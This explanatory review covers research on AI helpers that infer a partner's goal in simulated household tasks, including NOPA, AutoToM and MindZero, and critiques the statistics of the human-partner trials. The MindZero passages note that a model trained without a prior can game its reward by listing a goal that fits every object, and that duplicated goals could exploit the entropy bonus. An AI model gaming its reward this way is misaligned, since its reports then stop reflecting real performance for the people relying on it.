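Unlike the 2021 planner, which treated its inferred goal as certain, the NOPA helper chooses among three types of subgoal: conditions in the proposed goals, conditions that come up along the way (such as the partner holding a plate), and conditions that were true at the start (such as a fork being in its drawer). It gives each one a value and pursues the highest:

V = w_r × p × max(L_M − L_H, 0) − w_c × L_H − w_m × ΔD

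The symbols mean:

- **V** is the value of the subgoal in the current state of the home.
- **p** is the probability that the task will require the subgoal, measured as the share of particles that include it.
- **L_M** is the number of steps the partner would need to reach the subgoal. If the particles give different numbers, the helper uses the smallest.
- **L_H** is the number of steps the helper would need.
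- **ΔD** is the added change to the home. It is the difference from the starting state after the subgoal is reached, minus the difference now, so it is negative when the helper puts something back.
- **w_r, w_c and w_m** are weights for the time saved, the helper's effort and the added change. The researchers set them to 1, 1 and 5, although the paper prints the last one as w_d.

The "max" means that a subgoal has no benefit if the partner could reach it sooner than the helper.

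Suppose the partner needs a plate, and 11 of the 20 particles have it going to the kitchen table and nine to the coffee table. The helper could put the plate on the kitchen table or hand it to the partner. In this invented example, either action adds one change to the home:

| Option | p | L_M | L_H | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put the plate on the kitchen table | 0.55 | 30 | 10 | 0.55 × 20 − 10 − 5 | −4 |
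| Hand the plate to the partner | 1 | 25 | 8 | 1 × 17 − 8 − 5 | 4 |
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 | 0 |

Handing over the plate has the highest value because the partner will have to hold it whichever table it is for. Putting it on the kitchen table would be better than waiting if p were above 0.75, and better than handing it over if p were above 0.95.

### Waiting, handing over and putting back

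The formula includes the starting conditions as subgoals, which lets the helper wait without a separate option for waiting. If the salt is still in its cupboard, "salt in the cupboard" takes no steps and changes nothing, so its value is 0. The helper therefore stays where it is when every subgoal that requires action has a negative value. This fits the table-setting episode, where the helper did nothing for the first eight steps.

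In another of the paper's examples, the partner is standing next to the fridge. The helper picks up an apple, hands it to the partner, and goes to get something else while the partner puts the apple in the fridge. The helper hands the apple over to save time, rather than because it hasn't inferred where the apple should go.

The helper can also put back things that nobody needs. In one episode, it is holding a fork when the partner puts another one on the table, and it infers that the table now has enough. Returning the fork saves the partner no time, so the first part of the formula is zero, but it undoes one change, which adds 5. If the drawer is three steps away, the value is −3 + 5 = 2, which is better than waiting. If it is eight steps away, the value is −8 + 5 = −3, and the helper would keep holding the fork.

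The plate example assumes that the helper can predict its partner's actions 25 or 30 steps ahead, but the actual predictions cover only 15. If a condition appears in a proposed goal but in none of the predicted plans, the helper assumes that the partner would need 100 steps to satisfy it (L_M = 100). This assumption strongly affects the helper's choice. Putting the plate on the kitchen table now has a value of 0.55 × 90 − 10 − 5 = 34.5, so the helper would do it despite the uncertainty. Even if only four of the 20 particles included the kitchen table, the value would still be 0.2 × 90 − 10 − 5 = 3.

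The helper is much more cautious about subgoals its partner is about to reach. If the partner will reach a subgoal in 15 steps and the helper is certain the task requires it, helping is better than waiting only if the helper needs at most four steps. At five steps, the value is 10 − 5 − 5 = 0.

With these settings, the helper therefore tends to leave the next object to the partner and go after later ones. This should make it less likely that both go for the same object, but the helper then acts on weaker evidence about the later parts of the task. The researchers don't report how the results change with a number other than 100.

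### How the helpers compared

The researchers compared NOPA with four other helpers and three reduced versions of itself. They also tested an oracle, the 2021 hierarchical planner with the true goal, which had a speedup of 1.29. The paper gives no other speedup as a number. NOPA's own appears only as a bar in a chart, as do those of the other helpers, but the text describes how they compare:

| Helper | How it works | Result compared with NOPA |
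| --- | --- | --- |
| Single goal | The 2021 planner, following the network's most probable goal at each step | Lower speedup, especially with the small training set |
| Action vote | Infers goals as NOPA does, plans for each one and takes the most common first action | Lower speedup |
| Empowerment | Draws goals at random and pursues the condition that most often comes up along the way | Low speedup |
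| Random goal | The 2021 planner with a goal drawn at random at the start | Lower speedup |
| NOPA with random proposals | Has no network to suggest goals | Much less accurate goal inference |
| NOPA without inverse planning | Doesn't check proposals against the partner's actions | Significantly lower speedup |
| NOPA without returning objects | Has no penalty for changing the home | Marginally lower speedup, 11.2% more unnecessary changes |

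The order of NOPA, the single-goal helper and the random-goal helper was the same when people controlled the partner.

The researchers also tracked the F1 score of the predicted goals during each task. NOPA predicted goals most accurately early on, while the version without inverse planning took much longer to become accurate.

The table-setting episode suggests why inverse planning helps so early. At step 2, the partner had only started walking and had not moved any objects, so the network could infer little from comparing the current state with the starting state. The planner could already use the direction of the walk. NOPA's lead in accuracy is clearer in this episode than in the average over all episodes, which the researchers attribute to scaling each episode by the time the partner needs alone.

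The network matters because 20 goals drawn uniformly at random from the 661 would include the true goal only about 3% of the time. Random proposals could still be of some use, since some of the wrong goals would share conditions with the true one.

Considering several possible goals also helped. A helper that considers only one can commit to a wrong guess when another goal is almost as likely. Committing to one goal hurt performance more when the network had trained on only 300 episodes, because its best guess was wrong more often. Zhang and colleagues later found a similar effect in this test with a language model, which had a speedup of 19.1% with several hypotheses and 10.3% with one.

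The action-vote helper infers goals the same way NOPA does, so its lower speedup shows that the method for choosing subgoals matters too. One likely problem is that a vote counts how many plans begin with an action, not how much time the action would save. For example, the most common first action might be to fetch a fork that the partner is about to pick up.

The researchers call the oracle an upper bound on helping performance. The bound is not strict, because the oracle uses the older planner. A helper that knew the true goal and chose its subgoals with NOPA's formula might do better, for example by handing over an apple at the fridge.

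### Helping without guessing the goal

The empowerment helper comes from a different idea about assistance. A robot may be able to help someone without knowing what they want, by giving them more control over their surroundings. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, measured this control as empowerment:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

Here s is the current state, A is a sequence of the person's actions, and S_T is the state after T steps. I is mutual information, which measures how much the actions determine the outcome, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. When actions have predictable results, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. If a person can reach four places and a robot clears a path to 12 more, the person's empowerment rises from log₂ 4 = 2 bits to log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

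Du and colleagues tested this in a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person. The robot can move the blocks but doesn't know where the person wants to go. They ran 100 trials with the person starting in a corner and 100 with the person starting in the centre. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal, and the average number of steps in those trials:

| Robot's method | Start in a corner | Start in the centre |
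| --- | --- | --- |
| Infers the goal from two options, including the true one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two options, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from every space in the grid | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Increases empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

Goal inference worked best when the robot had a short list that included the true goal. With a long or wrong list, the robot sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no new evidence, and neither made any progress for the rest of the 1,000 steps. The empowerment robot avoided this but took longer to help. The average of 2.27 steps in the third row is low only because it excludes the half of the trials in which the person never arrived.

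In Online Watch-And-Help, the empowerment helper had a low speedup, and the researchers conclude that effective assistance requires inferring the goal. The result supports this for their test, but not much further, for two reasons. First, their helper draws 20 goals at random and looks for a condition that many of the plans share, rather than calculating empowerment. Second, the test favors goal inference because the network trains on the same five tasks it is tested on. A partner who wanted to clear the table would have a goal outside that set, and Du and colleagues found that goal inference can fail in such cases.

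Increasing one person's empowerment can also disempower someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures how much influence a bystander loses because of what the assistant has learned to do. Online Watch-And-Help can't reveal this problem because only the partner and the helper are in the apartment.

### When to commit to a goal

The benefit of goal inference also depends on how much the possible goals have in common. Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, tested this in a grid of rooms with locked doors. The partner has to collect keys of the right colours to reach its goal. The helper can pass through walls, and it can fetch keys and open doors for the partner. There are two to six possible goals, and the partner needs 40 steps on average when it works alone.

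Their own helper updates the probability of each goal continuously. It then picks the key or door with the highest expected saving, which is the saving under each goal multiplied by that goal's probability, added up over all the goals. The other helpers in this table use the same idea of savings but treat the goals differently:

| Helper | Average steps saved | Trials with any saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
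| Updates its probabilities throughout | 13.7 | 64.7% |
| Commits when a goal's probability is slightly above an even share | 12.0 | 62.3% |
| Treats all goals as equally likely throughout | 10.1 | 45.2% |
| Commits after six of the partner's actions | 9.9 | 58.4% |

The helper that treated all goals as equally likely still saved about three quarters as many steps as the best helper. A locked door can block several goals, so opening it often helps whichever goal the partner has. Few objects in a kitchen are useful in this way. A salmon helps with stocking the fridge or preparing a meal, but not with the other three tasks. This may partly explain why the empowerment helper did so poorly in Online Watch-And-Help.

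Committing early worked well with only two possible goals. The helper that committed once a goal's probability had risen slightly saved 14.5 steps, compared with 14.4 for the one that kept updating. With four goals, the first saved 13.8 steps and the second 17.0. Shen and colleagues explain that the partner often passes close to one goal on its way to another, so a helper that commits early can choose the wrong one, and these helpers never reconsidered their choice.

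Committing to a goal early worked less well when the partner was less predictable. A partner that took a random action 20% of the time needed 75.3 steps alone. It needed 50.6 with the helper that kept updating, 51.8 with the one that treated all goals as equally likely, and 59.6 with either of the helpers that committed, so settling on a goal too soon was worse than ignoring the goal.

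## Do language models make better helpers in this test?

The helper in *NOPA* had two advantages that would be hard to get in a real home. Its network had trained on thousands of episodes labelled with the true goal, and it predicted its partner's actions with a copy of the partner's planner. A language model has learned from text what people usually do with plates and forks, so it might manage without either advantage.

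In simulated tests from 2025 and 2026, language models that only guessed the goal gave speedups of about 2% to 18%. Those that also weighed their guesses against the partner's actions, or were trained to do so, mostly did better, with speedups of up to 28%. None of the published comparisons includes the full 2023 helper, so it is still unclear whether language models outperform it.

### Checking guesses against actions

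Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried the simplest approach to Online Watch-And-Help in *AutoToM*. At every step, OpenAI's GPT-4o received the state of the home and the partner's action, and proposed 20 possible goals. The cautious planner from 2023 then chose what the helper should do. Over 20 episodes, the average speedup was 6.8%, compared with 6.3% for a helper with the same planner and a randomly drawn goal, so GPT-4o's guesses helped only slightly more than a random goal.

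The researchers' own system, AutoToM, also used GPT-4o and the same planner, but its speedup was 27.7% in the June 2025 version of the paper. It repeats this cycle at every step:

1. Keep the goals that survived the previous step, and have the language model propose new ones until there are 20.
2. Ask the language model how likely the partner's latest action would be under each goal.
3. Multiply each goal's weight by that likelihood, as in Bayes' rule, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
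4. Drop every goal with a weight below 10%.

This method resembles the 2023 one, but the language model replaces both the trained network and the copy of the partner's planner. Also, an unexpected action lowers a goal's weight instead of eliminating the goal immediately. The last rule is still strict because at most ten goals can survive a step. If all 20 were equally likely, each would have a weight of 5% and none would survive.

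Zhang, Jin and colleagues designed AutoToM for questions about any mental state, so it also has to select which parts of a person's mind to include. It starts with as few as possible and adds more if the answer is too uncertain. In one of their examples, a florist called Kavya has seen fresh roses, which a monkey then damages without her knowledge. The question is whether she still believes they are fresh. Using only what she saw and what she believes, AutoToM gets a probability of 50%. It then adds her goal, making a beautiful bouquet, and her action, starting to arrange the roses. The probability rises to 97%, so it stops adding more.

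Extra complexity has a price in this search. AutoToM scores each version of its model as follows:

utility = −(entropy of the answer) − 0.02 × (number of hidden mental variables)

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 0.693 for an answer with 50% probability and 0.135 for one with 97%. The first version has two hidden variables and a utility of −0.733, and the second has three and a utility of −0.195. AutoToM accepts an answer once the utility reaches −0.693, the value for an even guess between two options with no penalty.

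AutoToM called the language model an average of 27 times per question on five question-answering tests. A helper that used it to reconsider the goal after every action would keep its partner waiting.

### Training without goal labels

In *MindZero*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models to produce the weighted goals in a single answer. The two projects share several researchers, including Tianmin Shu, who also worked on the 2021 and 2023 tests, so these results don't come from independent groups.

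At each step, the model reads a text description of the apartment, the partner's location, its important actions so far and what it is doing now. The model must reply with ten possible goals and a probability for each. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the partner has not touched anything yet and is walking towards "the kitchencabinet". The kitchen has four cabinets, three with forks and one with only condiment bottles, and the text doesn't specify which one the partner is approaching. The 2023 helper could use the exact direction in which the partner was walking, which this description leaves out.

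The training method is reinforcement learning. For each situation, the model writes 32 different answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. Nobody tells the model the partner's true goal. Instead, it gets a reward based on how well its list of goals explains what the partner did:

reward = Σ qᵢ × log(Lᵢ × Pᵢ) − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ

The sums run over the goals in the answer. For each goal, q is the probability the model assigns to it, and L and P are the likelihood and the prior, as in inverse planning.

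The last part of the formula is the entropy bonus, which is larger when the model spreads its probability over several goals.

Suppose the partner has picked up a plate, and the model lists only two goals. Setting the kitchen table has a likelihood of 0.4 and a prior of 0.2, which multiply to 0.08. Setting the coffee table has 0.2 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.02. In this invented example, the reward depends on the probabilities as follows:

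| Kitchen table / coffee table | First part | Entropy bonus | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% / 0% | −2.53 | 0 | −2.53 |
| 80% / 20% | −2.80 | 0.50 | −2.30 |
| 50% / 50% | −3.22 | 0.69 | −2.53 |

The best answer is 80% and 20%, the same ratio as 0.08 to 0.02. Those are also the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives if these are the only two goals. The model can therefore learn to give roughly the right probabilities without doing the calculation each time.

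However, the formula has no check for repeated goals, even though the prompt calls for diverse ones. If the model listed the kitchen table twice at 50% each, it would get the full entropy bonus without listing a different goal, for a reward of −1.83.

### Where the training signal comes from

In the household tests, Zhang and colleagues got the likelihoods and priors from Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. "No labels" therefore means that nobody recorded the partner's goals, but the small model still learned from another model's judgement of what people do at home.

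This makes the method easier to apply to real people than the 2023 method, which needed a program that acts like the partner. It also needs little data. Zhang and colleagues used 20 unlabelled episodes with 968 time steps in total, whereas the 2023 network had up to 6,000 labelled episodes.

Oddly, a model with about a sixtieth as many parameters as Qwen3-235B became a better helper than Qwen3-235B after learning from its judgements. This is possible because the large model only has to assess a proposed goal when it judges, but has to come up with the right goals and suitable probabilities itself when it helps.

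### Results in the simulated apartments

All the helpers in this comparison used the cautious planner from 2023, so only their goal inference differed. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 16 episodes, with three runs of each:

| Source of the goals | Speedup |
| --- | --- |
| Random goal | −2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% |
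| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7% |
| MindZero with Llama-3.2-3B | 4.3% |
| MindZero with Llama-3.1-8B | 17.4% |
| MindZero with Qwen3-4B | 19.1% |

A speedup of 19.1% makes an episode about 16% shorter. The trained model did much better than the untrained Qwen3-4B, and it used less than a fifth of the computation that Qwen3-235B did.

Its lead over Gemini-3-Flash is only 1.4 percentage points, which is too small to mean much with 16 episodes. If the speedup on one episode had been 22 points lower, the lead would have disappeared. The paper's table gives no margins of error. It is safer to conclude that a small trained model can match a good general one in this test.

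The training worked poorly with Llama-3.2-3B, which couldn't write its goals in the required format. Zhang and colleagues first trained it to imitate answers from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B. It learned the format, but they think it also memorised the poor guesses in those answers.

When trained to answer questions instead, the same small model, Llama-3.2-3B with MindZero, scored highest of the three trained household models. It answered 77.8% correctly in *MMToM-QA*, the test about a person searching for things in a household. Qwen3-4B scored lowest, at 72.7%, but was the best helper. Zhang and colleagues trained the models separately for the two tasks, and each question offers only two answers, whereas a helper has to come up with the possible goals itself. A high score on questions about people's minds is therefore a poor guide to how much time a model will save.

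### Would the large models do better with more thinking?

Because a helper has to decide in real time, Zhang and colleagues ran the large models without extended thinking, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. This is sensible for a home, but the table therefore doesn't show how well these models can infer goals at their best.

Thinking had mixed effects on question answering. On *MMToM-QA*, it raised GPT-5.2's score from 65.0% to 73.5%, but Qwen3-235B's score went from 54.5% to 54.0%. More thinking might therefore have made GPT-5.2 a better helper, but might not have improved Qwen3-235B. If speedup counts simulator steps, as it did in 2023, a slow answer wouldn't lower the score, though a person waiting for help would still notice the delay.

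Extra thinking might also make the guesses more stable. In the simpler test with coloured blocks on a grid, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash produced no speedup. Their predictions changed so often that the helper kept changing direction and never picked up a block before the task ended.

### What each part of the training adds

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of the Qwen3-4B helper with one part missing:

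| Version | Speedup |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 19.1% |
| No prior | 17.0% |
| Only one goal | 10.3% |
| No entropy bonus | 5.2% |

The prior is meant to stop the model from gaming the reward. Without it, the model can list a goal that includes every object in the apartment, because whatever the partner picks up will then fit. An exact calculation would give that goal a low likelihood, since someone who wanted to move everything would be no more likely to start with a fork than with anything else. But the language model judging the likelihood apparently rates it high. The prior corrects this by giving the goal a low probability, because hardly anyone wants every object in the apartment on the kitchen table.

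Removing the prior lowered the score by only 2.1 points, perhaps because the prompt already rules out many absurd goals. It lists the allowed objects and destinations and specifies that everything goes to the same place.

Limiting the model to one goal cost 8.8 points, because the helper then commits too early, like the single-goal helper in 2023.

The version without the entropy bonus could still list ten goals, yet it did worst. In the example with the two tables, removing the bonus leaves only the first part of the reward, which is highest, at −2.53, when the model gives its favourite goal a probability of 100%. The model can therefore learn to be certain even when the evidence is weak. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the model becoming overconfident in a single prediction too early. They don't explain why this version did even worse than the one with a single goal, which is just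 as certain by design.

### How much does the cautious planner protect the partner?

The random-goal helper made episodes only about 2% longer on average. The planner's formula gives less protection against wrong goals than this small increase suggests.

With the 2023 settings, the planner assumes that the partner would need 100 steps for anything it isn't expected to do soon, so even an unlikely delivery can look worthwhile. If the helper could put a plate on the kitchen table in ten steps, the value of doing so is 90p − 15, where p is the probability that the partner needs it there:

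| Probability that the partner needs it | Value | What the helper does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −6 | Waits, if it has no better option |
| 50% | 30 | Fetches the plate |
| 100% | 75 | Fetches the plate |

The helper waits only if the probability is below about 17%. This prevents the least promising trips if the goals' probabilities are well calibrated. But the planner can't correct for overconfidence, so if the model is certain of a wrong goal, the planner gives the trip a very high value. This fits the poor result without the entropy bonus, where the speedup fell to 5.2% with the same planner.

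Random goals might do little damage on average for two other reasons. A random goal can share objects with the true one, so the helper sometimes brings the right thing by luck. And unwanted deliveries may not hinder the partner if it didn't need those objects.

The planner may also help by considering single conditions instead of whole goals. If a model's guess shifts between one, two and three place settings, all three goals still need a plate, so fetching one remains worthwhile. This might be why the large models that failed with the coloured blocks were useful in the apartments. However, the blocks test used a different planner and a different task, and Zhang and colleagues didn't try the language models in the apartments with a less cautious planner, so we don't know how much of the speedup comes from the planner.

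### Can these speedups be compared with those from 2023?

The helper that knew the true goal in 2023 had a speedup of 129%, far above MindZero's 19.1%. It would be wrong to conclude that language models achieve only 15% of what is possible, because the conditions were different:

| | *NOPA* (2023) | *MindZero* (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test episodes | 100 | 16 |
| Types of task in the test | Five | Four, without the snacks |
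| Told the possible task types | No | Yes |
| Training episodes | Up to 6,000, with true goals | 20, without goals |
| Simulator | VirtualHome-Social | VirtualHome 2.2.4 |
| Partner | Two-level planner with tree search | Planner with tree search, settings not listed |
| View of the home | Complete for both characters | Described as partial |
| Speedup with the true goal | 129% | Not reported |

The list of task types is a real advantage for the language models, although the 2023 network had labelled examples to learn from.

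It is less clear how much of the home each agent can see. Zhang and colleagues describe their household test as partially observable, but the prompt lists what is inside the fridge and the closed cabinets, so the model that infers the goal is given the locations of these objects. If the partner's view is the limited one, the partner would have to search, and opening a cabinet would no longer show that it wants something inside. That would make its goal harder to infer, but a helper with this information could also save a searching partner more time. The speedup could therefore be higher or lower than if the partner had a complete view.

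According to the paper's main text, training and testing used different apartments, but the appendix lists apartment 3 for both. One of those entries may be a misprint for apartment 4, the only one of the seven missing from both lists if they are numbered 0 to 6. If it isn't, some of the testing took place in an apartment used for training.

Even the two language-model projects are hard to compare with each other. With the same kind of planner, the random-goal helper had a speedup of 6.3% in *AutoToM* and −2.2% in *MindZero*. Task size may be one reason. In *AutoToM*, a partner stocking the fridge could want up to 15 objects, compared with at most seven in 2023, so a helper has more time to be useful once the goal is clear.

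AutoToM and MindZero with Qwen3-4B look equally good when each is compared with the random-goal helper in its own test. AutoToM was 21.4 points better and MindZero was 21.3 points better, but with only 20 and 16 episodes, the close match may be a coincidence. There is no direct comparison because Zhang and colleagues left AutoToM out of their household helping test, as it was too slow.

A fair test of whether language models are better helpers would run the complete 2023 helper, a language model, and a helper that is told the true goal on the same episodes. It would give all three the same information about the home and the possible tasks.

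### Agents that talk, and newer models

Language models can also help by talking, as in *Communicative Watch-And-Help*. The agents in that test already share the goal, so a good result is evidence that they divide the work well, but it doesn't show whether a helper can work out what someone wants.

General models have continued to improve since GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* compares newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, on questions about what people in a scenario know and believe. Its strictest measure counts a scenario only if the model answers every version of the question correctly. The best score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3, and the newer models do much better, though not as well as people. A current model would probably also guess household goals better than the models in the *MindZero* comparison. How much time that would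 save depends on whether the model can propose goals unprompted, give them sensible probabilities and keep its guesses steady long enough for the helper to act on them.

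## What changed when real people took the partner's place?

When people controlled the partner in 2021 and 2023, the helpers ranked in the same order as they had with the scripted partner. People differed most clearly from the script when the helper had the wrong goal. They noticed that it was working against them and changed their plans, so they finished more tasks than the scripted partner did. Most other comparisons showed no significant difference, but the trials were too small to show that people and the script are equivalent.

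### The trials

| Year | People | What they did | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 6 | Did the tasks alone | 30 tasks, two people per task |
| 2021 | 12 | Worked with one of three helpers, then rated it | 90 trials on the same 30 tasks |
| 2021 | 8 | Judged how human the partner's behaviour looked in replays | 15 videos each |
| 2023 | 10 | Worked alone or with one of three helpers | 40 trials on 10 tasks |
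| 2026 | 12 | Worked alone or with one of three helpers | Four tasks |

Puig and colleagues drew 30 tasks at random from the test set, six for each household activity. The three helpers were the hierarchical planner with an inferred goal, the hybrid helper, and the hierarchical planner with a random goal. Each of the 12 people did seven or eight trials and worked with every helper at least twice.

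The ten people in the *NOPA* study had never used the system and didn't know whether their helper was NOPA, the single-goal helper or the random-goal helper. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues recruited Johns Hopkins University students for sessions of about an hour. They compared helpers that got their goals from Qwen3-4B, MindZero (trained from Qwen3-4B) and Gemini-3-Flash.

Everyone controlled the partner through a computer interface. In 2021, people clicked on a visible object or a room and chose an action such as "open" from a menu, or moved with the arrow keys. They had the same view of the home as the scripted partner and could take the same actions. The 2026 screen also showed a map, the person's progress towards the goal and the helper's state.

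Puig and colleagues gave people a short tutorial, showed them the exact goal and asked them to finish as fast as possible. This is a sensible way to check the planner, because the person and the program then have the same task. But someone who has a precise goal, chooses from a menu of actions and has been told to hurry has little opportunity to act differently from a planner. The trials therefore can't show how people behave when they set their own goals and pace.

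### Working around a helper with the wrong goal

In the 2021 study, people did significantly better than the scripted partner when working with only one of the three helpers, the planner with a random goal. This helper had the same wrong goals with both kinds of partner, so the difference came from the partner. People succeeded more often and so earned a higher average reward (|t(29)| = 2.36, p = .03).

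The paper illustrates this with the wine glass that the scripted partner and the helper keep moving back and forth. The person in the example left the glass alone, put everything else on the dinner table and then came back for it.

To do this, the person had to work out what the helper was trying to do and put off part of the job because of it. The scripted partner can do neither. The trial therefore relied on the person's ability to understand their partner, which Watch-And-Help is meant to test in the helper.

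If a person turns one failure into a success at step 200, the reward for that task rises from −1 to 0.2, which raises the average reward over 30 tasks by 1.2 / 30 = 0.04.

However, leaving the glass until last works only because the episode ends as soon as it reaches the table. The helper's goal was still to put the glass in the dishwasher, and in a real home it could have cleared the glass away before dinner. The method would also be harder with two disputed glasses, because the helper could take the first one back while the person fetched the second.

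The higher success rate therefore doesn't mean the helper performed any better with people. The people had to notice the problem and plan around it, and the success rate doesn't measure that effort. Testing with only the scripted partner is also misleading, because it includes failures that a person would have avoided.

The p-value of .03 is not strong evidence by itself. Puig and colleagues made this comparison for three helpers, and three independent tests would produce at least one p-value below .05 about 14% of the time even if there were no real differences. The explanation is convincing mainly because the scripted partner cannot break out of the loop, and the researchers show a person doing so.

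### What people thought of the helpers

After each trial in 2021, people rated the helper from 1 to 7 on how much it knew about the goal, how helpful it was, and whether they would trust it to do its job. A helpfulness score of 1 meant that the helper had made things worse, and 4 meant neutral.

Puig and colleagues report that the ratings agreed with the objective scores. Each helper received about 30 ratings per question, and the averages appear only in a chart. The agreement suggests that speedup and reward reflect something people care about. But one of the three helpers pursued random goals, so raters had a large difference to notice. It's less clear whether people would agree with the scores when two helpers perform almost equally well.

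### Did the scripted partner behave like a person?

People working alone took slightly fewer steps than the scripted partner, but the difference was not significant (|t(29)| = 1.63, p = .11).

For the replay study, the researchers picked one video of a person and one of the scripted partner for each of the 30 tasks. The judges knew the goal and were told to focus on the actions, not the animation. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the character behaved like a human with that goal in that apartment. Eight judges rated 15 videos each, so each video received only two ratings on average.

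People scored 3.72 and the scripted partner 3.38 (|t(29)| = 1.35, p = .19). Puig and colleagues conclude that the scripted partner can produce plans similar to real people's.

The people's score is surprisingly low on a scale where 3 meant "neutral" and 5 meant "strongly agree". Judges were only moderately convinced that a person was in control, even when one was. This may be because clicking through menus makes anyone look a little odd. If so, the rating is a poor way to tell people and planners apart, and similar scores are weaker evidence that they behave alike.

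The judges wrote that people sometimes looked more efficient because they didn't search unlikely places or keep going back and forth between rooms. The scripted partner occasionally searched rooms in a strange order. This fits its design, because it starts out treating a wine glass as equally likely to be in the fridge or in a cabinet.

This difference could affect the speedup. A helper can save more steps for a partner that searches inefficiently, so the same helper might save a real person less time. The problem is smaller in the 2023 test, where the partner can see the whole apartment and doesn't have to search.

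### No significant difference is not equivalence

Puig and colleagues also compared the rewards that people and the scripted partner earned with the same helper. They found no significant difference for the planner with an inferred goal (p = .1) or the hybrid helper (p = .62), so they concluded that working with the scripted partner is, in general, "comparable to collaboration with real humans".

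That conclusion is too strong. A p-value above .05 can mean two things are nearly the same, or that the study was too small or noisy to detect a difference. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call treating such a result as "no difference" one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science.

The human-likeness ratings show the problem. The difference between the averages is 3.72 − 3.38 = 0.34 points. Dividing it by the t value gives the standard error, and for 30 pairs of videos a 95% interval extends 2.045 standard errors in each direction:

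standard error = 0.34 / 1.35 ≈ 0.252

95% interval = 0.34 ± 2.045 × 0.252 ≈ −0.18 to 0.86

The result is therefore compatible with no difference, but also with people being rated almost one point more human on a five-point scale.

Showing that two things are practically the same requires an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, researchers decide which differences are too small to matter. They then test whether the true difference could fall outside that range in either direction. With the usual 5% threshold for each test, this means checking whether the entire 90% confidence interval lies inside the range. For example, Tomek and colleagues explain that two drugs count as bioequivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their effects on the relevant measure lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

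Puig and colleagues set no such range. If half a point on the rating scale is the largest difference that doesn't matter, the ratings fail the test, because the 90% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.77 and so extends past half a point. With this much variation between tasks, the interval extends 0.43 points on either side of the observed difference, so the study could have passed only if the two averages had been within 0.07 points of each other.

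### The same check for the other comparisons

For the steps and rewards, the text gives t values but no averages, so the differences can't be calculated in steps or points. They can be calculated in standard deviations. For each task, take the result with a person minus the result with the scripted partner. The average of these differences, divided by their standard deviation, is:

d = t / √n

Here n is the number of tasks. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains how to set the range for an equivalence test in standardised units of this kind. The intervals below are approximate:

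| Comparison of people with the scripted partner | Tasks | Difference in SDs | 95% interval | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps saved by people when working alone, 2021 | 30 | 0.30 | −0.08 to 0.67 | −0.01 to 0.61 |
| Reward with the planner, inferred goal, 2021 | 30 | 0.32 | −0.05 to 0.70 | 0.01 to 0.64 |
| Reward with the hybrid helper, 2021 | 30 | 0.09 | −0.28 to 0.46 | −0.22 to 0.40 |
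| Reward with the planner, random goal, 2021 | 30 | 0.43 | 0.06 to 0.80 | 0.12 to 0.74 |
| Performance with the NOPA helper, 2023 | 10 | 0.28 | −0.44 to 0.99 | −0.30 to 0.85 |

In the first four rows, a positive number means that people did better, assuming the researchers always subtracted in the same order. The text of *NOPA* doesn't specify which partner did better, so the last row shows only the size of the difference.

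If the differences in steps between people and the script had a standard deviation of 40 across tasks, the first row would be compatible with people being anywhere from 3 steps slower to 27 steps faster. A difference of 27 steps would matter in an episode of 80 or 100 steps.

If differences of up to half a standard deviation didn't matter, only the hybrid helper would pass the equivalence test. If the limit were 0.3 standard deviations, no helper would pass. These limits were chosen after the fact, so they illustrate how much the data can support but don't settle whether the partners are equivalent.

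The results for the two planners are more alike than their p-values suggest. Watch-And-Help treats the random goal as an exception and the inferred goal as evidence that real and simulated partners give comparable results, but the estimated differences are 0.43 for the random goal and 0.32 for the inferred one. People may have done slightly better with both for similar reasons, since an inferred goal also contains mistakes that a person could work around. People were also slightly faster alone, and the reward, unlike the speedup, doesn't adjust for that.

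The 2023 comparison is the least informative. It found no significant difference (t(9) = 0.87, p = .40), but it could easily have missed a substantial one. With ten tasks, a difference has to exceed about 0.72 standard deviations to be significant.

All of these calculations treat the tasks as the sample, so they don't fully account for the small number of people, each of whom did several trials. One unusually quick player could affect the results on many tasks.

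### How much time did helpers save people in 2026?

The 2026 study reports the steps for each task, so its results can be checked directly. The numbers in brackets are speedups over a person working alone:

| Task | Alone | Qwen3-4B | MindZero | Gemini-3-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 70 | 56 (23.7%) | 51 (37.5%) | 50 (38.4%) |
| 5 | 47 | 58 (−18.5%) | 44 (7.6%) | 39 (21.6%) |
| 8 | 47 | 43 (9.2%) | 41 (15.5%) | 44 (7.6%) |
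| 13 | 114 | 119 (−3.9%) | 97 (18.3%) | 91 (26.1%) |
| Average speedup | – | 2.6% | 19.7% | 23.4% |

Qwen3-4B slowed people down on two of the four tasks, although its average speedup was positive. On task 5, people needed 11 more steps with this helper than without it.

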